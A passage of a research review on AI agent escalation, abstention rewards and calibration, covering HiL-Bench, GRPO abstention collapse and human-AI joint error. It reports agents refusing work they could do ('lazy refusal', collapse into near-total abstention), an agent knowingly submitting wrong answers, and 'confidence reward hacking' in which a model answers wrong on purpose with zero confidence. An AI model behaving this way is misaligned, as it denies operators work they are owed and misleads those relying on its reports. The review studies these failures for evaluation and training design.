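| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would escalate most cases that it was certain to get right. The prompt in this test gave no costs, so the lower thresholds aren't wrong in themselves. By the cost rule, GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit an operator for whom an error costs about as much as two reviews, and GPT-5-nano's would suit one for whom it costs about as much as eleven. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could therefore make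 escalations jump even if the work stayed the same. Caution also didn't vary consistently with model size, as the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less so.

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy signal rose, so they ranked the cases roughly correctly, and their main fault was where they set the threshold. However, the researchers had put that signal in the prompt as a percentage, and a model can follow it without being able to predict its own mistakes. An evaluator could test for that ability by taking cases with the same signal and checking whether the model was wrong more often on those it escalated. The researchers recorded every prediction, so their data should allow this comparison, but they report escalation rates only by level of accuracy.

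They also ran the test without the signal. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by finding the accuracy level that had produced the same escalation rate when the signal was present. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on comments. If an operator gave it both kinds of work, it would tend to escalate loans it would get right and keep comments it would get wrong, which is a ranking fault.

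This estimate is indirect and assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without the signal. If a model becomes cautious because the prompt contains less evidence, the method counts that caution as low confidence. Several models' escalation curves also rise and fall, so one escalation rate can correspond to more than one level of accuracy.

### What prompting and training changed

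DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change the thresholds at which models escalate. They told models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and counted how often each model made the lower-cost choice. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62.0% of the time at first, 63.9% when told the costs, and 61.9% when allowed to reason at length without being told them. With both, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had improved with the costs alone. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model use the costs, and that the costs give it a reason to escalate.

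Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples produced better results. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error relative to a review, and escalate if the result was above 1. They covered hotels, loans and comments, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as a review. The trained model made the right choice in every test on films, which it had never seen in training, and its lowest score in any test was 98.3%.

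When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84% on hotels and loans. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from there. When errors cost four times as much as reviews, so that the exact accuracy matters, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it a good rule for using a probability of success, but not how to estimate one. In deployment, an agent trained this way would need a separate source of accuracy estimates for each case.

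### Tasks that require a question

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ambiguous and contradictory instructions like those that spoiled part of τ-bench. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with several gaps planted in it. Of the 1,131 gaps (an average of 3.8 per task), 42% are missing necessary facts, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are pairs of conflicting instructions. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick".

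Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

The agent has a tool to question a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues measure *precision*, the share of questions that target a planted gap, and *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their main measure, *Ask-F1*, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

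The pass rates below count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Pass rate with all information | Pass rate when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
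| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could solve most of these tasks when they had the information, but they missed many of the gaps. The fall in pass rates overstates this problem, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had a 61% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it would find all four gaps in a database task in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks. This 36% is close to the actual pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which asked about most of the gaps it faced.

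### Why a confidence curve misses these questions

A risk–coverage curve would be almost useless for judging the questions agents ask in HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. An agent attempting every task without help would therefore fail at least 95% of them. Even if it ranked the tasks perfectly and attempted only the best half, its selective risk would be at least 90%. Nearly every handover would count as warranted, whether the agent had identified the missing fact or asked something useless.

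Precision and recall measure individual questions. Precision is the share of requests for help that were needed, which is similar to the escalated-set failure rate. Recall is similar to the share of would-be failures that an agent escalates. Neither requires a forced attempt, because the people who planted a gap in the task know that the agent can't fill it alone. The gap also doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. An agent that assumes a "quick" pit stop means under three seconds may be sure of its answer, and a curve based on its confidence would then rank this case among the safest.

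The scores are accurate only if the list of planted gaps is complete, because a sensible question about any other gap counts as irrelevant. The model that judges questions also rejects some valid ones. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of relevant questions. Both problems make precision look lower than it is. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed gap may do an operator far more harm than an unnecessary question.

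A language-model judge's classifications of over 3,600 failures suggest that different models fail for different reasons. OpenAI's models mostly acted on false beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, so lowering their threshold for asking would probably have helped little. Claude Opus 4.6 more often seemed to notice the problem and carry on. The judge classed 20 of its failures on database tasks with the question tool as pursuing the wrong goal or knowingly giving a bad answer. In 8 of those, the agent had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. These cases look like the result of too high a threshold for asking, though 8 is a small sample.

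Newer models do better on software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of them and asked questions about 55% of the gaps, compared with about 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, from its predecessor's 9% to 15% on software tasks, and stayed at 39% on database tasks.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Each question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of a run the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 further tasks of each kind.

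Precision, recall, Ask-F1 and the pass rate all rose on the new tasks. The reward gave no points for solving the task, so the higher pass rate suggests that the model used the answers it received. Each version also improved on the kind of task it had not trained on, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, not just which questions suit databases or software.

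A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that the model learned to expect gaps everywhere, because every task in training and testing had them. Testing the trained model on tasks without gaps, with the question tool still available, would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

### Handing over to a stronger model

A model can also escalate a task to another model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, whose threshold for mid-task handovers depends on the steps remaining, also reports a test on real models. A small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, can hand a task to the 7-billion-parameter version. Both models are old and weak by 2026 standards, but each attempted all 257 tasks and automatic tests checked every answer, so the outcomes are known whether or not a task was escalated.

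While the small model writes, a separate statistical model estimates its chance of success from three running averages, all based on the probabilities the small model gives to possible next words. The estimate was close to useless at the start, with an AUROC of 0.51, but reached 0.76 by the end. The uncertainty at a single moment was less reliable. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, it was briefly higher on successful answers than on failed ones, because the small model was confident in some wrong answers and unsure of some correct ones. The running averages, which retained earlier evidence, didn't lose accuracy in this stretch.

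The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It solved 74.7% of all tasks, whereas escalating the same number at random would have solved about 69.2%. Escalating every task that the small model failed would have solved 83.3%, because the large model solved 54 of those 97 tasks. The system achieved about 39% of the possible gain over random escalation.

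An early handover also avoids generating the rest of the small model's answer. To solve about 75% of tasks, the system produced 30% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than one that waited for complete answers before escalating, and about as many as the small model alone. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, even though the large model's cost more. Adjusting for that would probably preserve the advantage over waiting, but would not support the conclusion that escalation adds almost no cost. The threshold was also tuned on the same tasks, which tends to make the result look better.

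### Which tests could detect offloading

A test can detect offloading only if the agent decides when to escalate, escalating saves the agent some work, and there is evidence of whether the agent would have succeeded alone.

| Test | Who decides to escalate | Does escalating spare the agent work? | What is known about an unaided attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Nobody, as agents only state their confidence | No | The outcome of every run |
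| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The model | No, it has already made its prediction | Whether the prediction matches the human decision |
| Trinh and colleagues | The model | Hardly, as it continues after each answer | It would almost always fail |
| *Knowing When to Ask for Help* | A threshold on a separate estimate | Yes | The outcome of every task |

None of these tests meets all three conditions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju come closest, since their test can show that a model escalates predictions that were worth implementing. But the model has nothing to gain by escalating, so a high threshold reflects caution or how the model interprets the prompt. HiL-Bench can show that an agent asks pointless questions, but not that it hands over work it could have done. The clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues plot risk against coverage for complete agent runs, but they too use a confidence threshold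 to decide which cases go to a person. Ling and colleagues measured Abstention Inflation using forced attempts, which supply the missing outcomes when a model makes that choice itself, but their logic questions gave the model little work to avoid.

HiL-Bench could test for offloading with only a modest change. Its tasks also exist in a version with all the missing information restored, and the four models in the table solved between 67% and 91% of those within three attempts. Evaluators could let agents end a run on these complete tasks by handing the task over, then make them attempt the tasks they handed over. If an agent mainly handed over long tasks that it then solved, it would be offloading them.

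## How rewards for asking change the curve

An agent that hands over long tasks it could have solved may have learned to do so in training. If success, failure and asking earn $R_s$, $R_f$ and $R_a$ points, an agent with a chance $p$ of success earns more on average by asking when

$$p < \frac{R_a - R_f}{R_s - R_f} .$$

With one point for success and none for failure, the threshold equals the credit for asking. Another common scheme gives $+1$ for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the threshold should be 75%, which requires a penalty of 3 rather than 4. Asking scores one point less than success, which accounts for the review, so an error should score four points less than success, or $-3$.

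Some rewards count only whether the task gets solved, whether by the agent or the human. If the human always succeeds, asking then earns full credit, and only a penalty for questions gives the agent a reason to try. *PACT* (2026) describes a system for robots that assist people, and its reward includes such a penalty. The robot gets 1 for acting correctly without asking and loses 1 for acting wrongly. Asking subtracts $k$, and adds 1 only if the robot needed to ask. If $p$ is the chance that the robot would be right without asking, asking has the higher expected reward when $p$ is below $(2-k)/3$, which is 60% for a penalty of 0.2. To compute this reward, developers have to know whether the robot would have been right on its own. Trinh and colleagues had similar knowledge when they trained on their question score, because they had planted the gaps themselves.

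*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to decisions made partway through an answer. The best policy stops when the expected reward from continuing is lower than the credit for abstaining. The researchers trained a small network to estimate the chance of success from the language model's internal activations, then used the credit as a cut-off rather than in training the language model. A Qwen2.5 model that solved 43% of a set of olympiad maths problems reached 91% accuracy when it abstained on all but a tenth of them, compared with 75% for the best alternative method.

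### Moving along the curve or changing it

When the credit is only a cut-off, changing it moves the agent along an existing curve. Training can have the same effect. Agent A from the earlier example would fail 20 of 100 tasks. It would fail 80% of the 10 tasks it ranks as riskiest, 35% of the next 20, 10% of the next 30, and 5% of the last 40. Suppose it knows these rates and learns to maximise its reward.

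| Credit for asking | Tasks escalated | Selective risk | Total cost in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 13.3% | 58 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 7.1% | 50 |
| 0.92 | 60 | 5% | 68 |
| 0.97 | 100 | undefined | 100 |

A credit of 0.92 turns agent A into agent C, which escalates too much. This is a threshold fault, which the developers can fix by lowering the credit.

Training can also make a model worse at ranking its cases, and adjusting the penalty for asking does not fix the ranking. Luo and colleagues found this problem when training rewarded only correct answers. After training on multi-step factual questions, a model's accuracy on the most confident tenth of its answers to other kinds of question fell from 59.1% to 52.6%. After training on maths, it fell from 54.7% to 46.4%. Accuracy on the most confident half fell by only 2 to 3 points, so the ranking probably got worse as well as the answers.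 The model trained on factual questions had become confident about nearly everything, and on a comparison set of factual questions its stated confidence averaged 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong.

### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

A reward with the right threshold can still produce a model that abstains on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens under the $+1$, $-\lambda$, 0 scheme.

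Suppose the penalty is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. Of every 100 training questions, 80 are hard and 20 are easy. The model has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 95% chance for an easy one. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.7. Averaged over all the questions, a model that answers everything loses 2.36 points per question, one that answers only the easy questions earns 0.145, and one that answers nothing earns zero.

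Training adjusts the model's willingness to answer, $v$, which gives a probability of answering $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $v_0$ is the original willingness and $\beta$ the strength of this penalty, the push on $v$ from one question is

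$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\Big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\Big] .$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score from answering. The last is the pull back towards the original model. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

1. The model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on most questions, so training lowers its willingness to answer.
2. The questions share the model's parameters, so willingness falls on the easy questions too.
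3. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, so does the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The model hardly ever answers an easy question and so hardly ever earns the points that would encourage it to answer more.
4. The pull towards the original model has the same factor, so it disappears at the same time.

The KL penalty for changing the model doesn't prevent such a large change because the penalty for never answering is limited. If the original model answered 88% of questions, that penalty is $\beta\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 0.02 points per question when $\beta$ is 0.01. In the example, never answering avoids a loss of about two points. Che and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, because the penalty would then grow without limit as answers became rarer.

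The reward curve barely shows the loss of coverage. In the example, the average reward rises from −2.36 towards zero, which is 94% of the way to the best possible score, while coverage falls to zero. Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. Changing the penalty at this stage would do little, because the vanishing factor multiplies the new penalty too.

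The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything must lose points on average, which means that the average chance of success is below the threshold.
- The questions must share a signal of limited range that controls willingness to answer. If each question had its own parameter, training would settle each one on the correct side of the threshold.
- Abstaining must be an action that the model can choose during training.

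The silence may not be permanent, because the model's willingness can gradually shift towards the questions worth answering until the average reward turns positive. But this may take far longer than developers would normally train.

### What group normalisation does to the penalty

Many developers use a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages that response.

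When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, with reward $r$. The average is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt7/8$, so the answer's advantage is $\sqrt7$ if it is right and $-\sqrt7$ if it is wrong. The size of the penalty cancels out, so the model is effectively trained with a penalty of 1, whose threshold is 50%, even if the developers chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%. Training then encourages answers with success rates between 50% and 82%, which the developers wanted the model to withhold.

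This applies when fewer than about one response in $G$ is an answer. When answers are more common, normalisation changes the speed of training but does not move the threshold. For questions between the two thresholds, the two effects balance at an answer rate of around $1/G$, so the group size determines how often the model answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a related result for rewards whose size encodes the confidence the operator wants. If a group contains two distinct reward values in fixed proportions, normalisation removes the effect of the rewards' size.

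Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the intended penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response abstains and sampling new ones doesn't prevent it either. Che and colleagues show that this resampling doesn't change the reward's average push towards abstaining per response generated.

### Tests on 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5 models answering short factual questions. On four-fifths of the training questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to begin with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the model's exact probability of answering. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the collapse.

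The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so its escalated-set failure rate on these questions was 3–6%, far below the 18% needed to justify abstaining under this penalty.

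A control run used the same random draws but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original model was below $2\times10^{-10}$, as expected from the theory, which predicts that both vanish. The reward gradient in the control was 108.

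The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to refuse. It too collapsed within ten steps, then answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more before it recovered. At the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0 but its mean was only 0.65, so it was still declining many questions it could have answered. This was a single run, so it can't show how long such a collapse usually lasts.

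These tests show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They tested one family of models and a single decision at the start of each response, whereas an agent may escalate at any of dozens of steps and in its own words. The experiments cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters produce both answers and refusals, but the full proof does not.

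Other developers have used similar rewards without a collapse. TruthRL, the method with a penalty of 1 described earlier, reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues explain that TruthRL's threshold is already 50%, so normalisation doesn't move it, and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than refusing.

### Credit that depends on ability

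In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a small reward for abstaining led a search agent to abstain on almost every question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no reward for abstaining, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of them and answered none correctly.

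An agent that can answer half the questions should ignore a credit of 0.05 for refusing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search. Normalisation could also explain it. Early in training, many groups probably contained no correct answers. If only one response in such a group refuses, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ whether the credit is 0.05 or 1. Under either explanation, the agent learned to refuse before it had learned to do the work, which is the kind of offloading that concerns an operator.

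The agent did not collapse when it first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searching. Raising the fixed credit from 0 to 0.8 then reduced its coverage from 99% to 56% and its selective risk from 44% to 25%. But the credit didn't set the threshold precisely. An agent that refuses every question it has less than an 80% chance of answering correctly should be right on more than 80% of the questions it does answer, and this one was right on 75%.

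The researchers' alternative, AWA-RL, sets a separate credit for abstaining on each training question. They first measure $p_i$, how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets the question right. The credit is $1 - p_i^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ lowers the credit. At $\gamma = 1$ the agent should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and at $\gamma = 0.2$ when it is above about 25%. If the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, the credit falls and can become a penalty.

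When training started from scratch, AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ kept the agent at 75% coverage and 46% accuracy, so it prevented the collapse. After the example searches, the advantage over a fixed credit was smaller:

| Reward for abstaining | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.2 | 76% | 35% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 78% | 34% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 66% | 29% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 69% | 30% |
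| Fixed, 0.6 | 58% | 25% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 62% | 26% |

Interpolating between the fixed credits suggests that AWA-RL's selective risk is about one to three points lower than theirs at equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that precision, the accuracy on answered questions, rose from 55.9% to 66.2% at $\gamma = 0.2$. But coverage also fell from 99% to 81%, and a fixed credit with the same coverage would have produced roughly seven points of that ten-point rise in precision.

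*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates ability during training instead of beforehand. The method starts from the scheme with a penalty of 1. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts in a group succeed, it adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention in that group. This encourages abstaining when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. The adjustment comes after normalisation because changing the reward itself would raise the group's average on hard questions and weaken the encouragement for rare correct answers. When Pan, Zhao and colleagues changed the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

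The evidence that TIAR improves abstention is weak. It beat the unadjusted scheme on 17 of 31 datasets in one training run, but if the two were equally good, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time. The datasets mainly test whether a model abstains on unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise, rather than on questions it would get wrong. TIAR also makes no adjustment when every response in a group abstains, so it could not correct a model that had already collapsed into always abstaining.

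### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold only in deployment. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the reported confidence, the reward is

$$w\,Y + 1 - (Y - s)^2 ,$$

with a weight $w$ greater than 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which on average is lowest when $s$ equals the true chance of success. The push on $s$ is proportional to $p - s$, so it disappears only when the confidence is correct. There is no abstention for the model to become stuck in.

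With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Both results are much better than the collapse under the penalty scheme. However, a small added component computed the confidence from the model's internal activations. The researchers did not test confidence expressed in the model's written output, which is what most operators of commercial models have to use.

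### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The weight on correctness matters because a reward for accurate confidence can encourage a model to give wrong answers. A model that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence has perfectly accurate confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

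Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and the developers subtract $k$ times the Brier score. A model that tries its best and reports its true chance $p$ earns on average

$$p - k\,p(1-p) .$$

A model that gives up and reports zero confidence earns nothing. With $k = 1$, trying and reporting its confidence honestly earns $p^2$, so trying is always better than giving up, though only slightly on very hard questions. With $k = 2$, the same behavior earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

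Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several such rewards. In one test, they asked factual questions after removing some of the supporting documents. The *log score* reward in the table is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
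| Correctness and Brier score, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k = 2$, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up where it was likely to fail. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of maths problems the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another it had hardly any effect, even on the hard problems. We can calculate where giving up earns more reward than trying to answer, but this doesn't tell us whether a model will learn to give up there in a particular training run.

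This behaviour can also make a model's ranking look better. Every deliberate error has zero confidence, so it goes to the end of the ranking and raises AUROC. The behaviour shows up in the full-coverage error, which rises when the model stops trying to answer correctly.

### Training on the curve itself

Luo and colleagues trained models directly on a version of AURC. They pooled 1,536 responses at a time, ranked them by stated confidence, and gave each a weight that increases with its rank. The reward is the weight for a correct answer and minus the weight for a wrong one. As with the confidence report, the model always answers during training, so it can't learn to refuse. It also can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because a correct answer gets a higher reward at any level of confidence.

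This is the best evidence among these methods that training can improve the ordering. The table gives each model's accuracy on the half of the questions it was most confident about, after training on multi-step factual questions.

| Training reward | Same kind of question | Other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| Correctness only | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 50.4% | 55.3% |
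| Ranking | 57.2% | 59.5% |

At full coverage, the model trained on ranking was usually about as accurate as the others, so its advantage came mainly from how it ordered its answers. The advantage was smaller after training on maths, at 76.4% against 73.6% for the model trained with the Brier score. The advantage also depended on the size of the pool of responses. With a third as many, AURC on other kinds of question rose from 0.41 to 0.48, worse than the untrained model's 0.44.

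For operators who need only one part of the curve, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on the largest coverage that keeps the error rate within a chosen limit. The method finds the confidence threshold that achieves this coverage, then rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the reverse. Training uses several error limits so that the confidence scores remain useful at more than one. Because this rule alone would reward a wrong answer given with low confidence, the method also needs a large enough separate reward for correctness.

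A different training reward may also extend the range of thresholds without lowering the curve. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compared its method with a reward combining correctness and Brier score on a 30-billion-parameter model. The two risk–coverage curves were similar, but the paper reports that its own model could reach lower coverage and lower risk. That would help an operator who needs very few errors.

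### Comparing checkpoints before and after training

To find out what a reward for asking has done to an agent, an evaluator can compare a saved version from before the training, called a checkpoint, with one from after it:

1. Run both checkpoints several times on the same cases, recording each decision and any confidence score.
2. Force each checkpoint to attempt the cases it escalated. Use the same forcing prompt on some of the cases it kept, as a control.
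3. Plot both risk–coverage curves up to full coverage. A change at the right-hand end is a change in the agent's ability, or in how hard it tries.
4. Compare selective risk at equal coverage. If the newer agent keeps 60% of cases, compare it with the earlier agent's most confident 60%.
5. List the cases that the earlier agent kept and the newer one escalates. Count how many the earlier agent solved and how many the newer one solves when forced.

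Suppose that the earlier checkpoint received 200 tasks, escalated 20 and failed 36 of the other 180, or 20%. The newer one escalates the same 20 and 60 more. The break-even failure rate is 25%, and results on the remaining 120 tasks have not changed. Four outcomes for the 60 newly escalated tasks would mean different things:

| Solved by the earlier checkpoint | Solved by the newer one when forced | Selective risk on the 120 kept tasks | Likely explanation |
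|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 10% | The newer agent escalates more of its likely failures, and the extra reviews are worth their cost |
| 48 | 48 | 20% | The extra escalations are no better than a random choice |
| 57 | 57 | 27.5% | The newer agent hands over work that it does unusually well |
| 48 | 12 | 20% | Training has damaged the agent's ability, or it isn't trying |

The last row shows why the evaluator needs the earlier checkpoint. The newer agent would fail 80% of the tasks it has started to escalate, so if the evaluator forced only that agent to attempt them, the escalations would look fully warranted.

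If the newer agent escalates nearly everything, its decisions can't provide a curve. But its stated confidence, or the small probability it still assigns to answering each case, may still rank the cases. If that ranking is as good as the earlier agent's, the operator may be able to recover the lost coverage by moving the cut-off. If the ranking is worse, the developers will have to return to the earlier checkpoint or train again with a different reward.

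The evaluator should repeat the comparison during training, since the 7-billion-parameter model would have looked permanently silent at step 5,000 but largely recovered at step 8,000. A quick check is to plot the reward alongside coverage on cases that the earlier checkpoint solves almost every time. In the smaller model, this would have shown the collapse by the tenth step, even though the average reward rose early in training in two of the three runs.

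## Setting the handoff threshold when human reviewers also make mistakes

Selective risk leaves out whatever happens to a case after the agent hands it over. If the agent escalates everything, people do all the work and the overall error rate is the reviewers' error rate. The ordinary risk–coverage curve doesn't include reviewers' errors, so if the agent ranks its cases well, the curve keeps falling as coverage approaches zero, and escalating everything looks ideal.

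To include their mistakes, let $h$ be the share of escalated cases that the human gets wrong. The error rate of agent and human together is

$$W = c\,r + (1-c)\,h ,$$

which is joint risk plus the human's errors as a share of all cases. At full coverage, $W$ is the agent's full-coverage error, and at zero coverage it is the human's error rate on the whole workload. Random escalation gives a straight line between those two points. If the agent escalates the right cases, the curve dips below the line, and its lowest point is the coverage with the fewest errors. As the result from Palomba and colleagues implies, escalation reduces errors only if people fail less often than the agent on the cases it hands over.

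### Ovarian scans and 66 doctors

Konuk, Welch and colleagues made this argument in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a paper for the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. They used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The correct diagnoses came from tissue analysis. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the scans, about 14 per examination, so the researchers could calculate the error rate of doctors and AI together at any coverage.

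Each of the seven kinds of neural network tested did better combined with doctors, at the combination's best coverage, than the network or the doctors did alone. On scans from unfamiliar ultrasound devices, the combinations scored about 4% higher on F1, which reflects both missed cancers and false alarms, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. The best coverage was 60% for one network and 95% for another, and referring more patients to doctors beyond that point made the results worse.

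These results are somewhat optimistic. The main test set had only 278 patients, and for each network the researchers reported whichever measure of certainty gave the lowest joint error at any threshold. They also combined existing readings, so they couldn't measure how doctors would perform on a working day made up only of cases the AI was unsure about. Such gains aren't typical, either. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

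Some later work still counts only the cases the AI keeps. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested systems that trace blood vessels in retinal images and pass doubtful pixels to a clinician. The best combination of methods removed about 80% of errors while deferring 25% of pixels. But this figure compares the error rate on all pixels with the rate on accepted pixels, so it doesn't depend on whether the clinician labels the deferred ones correctly.

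### When the human would fail too

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of misreading a blurred record, and a clerk has a 55% chance. For an unusual form, the agent's chance is 30% and the clerk's is 2%. A rule based only on the agent's risk would send the record to the clerk first, even though review reduces the chance of error by 28 percentage points for the form and only 5 for the record.

With the break-even failure rate $b$, the cost of a review relative to an error, keeping a case costs $p$ on average and escalating it costs $b + h$. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

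$$p - h > b ,$$

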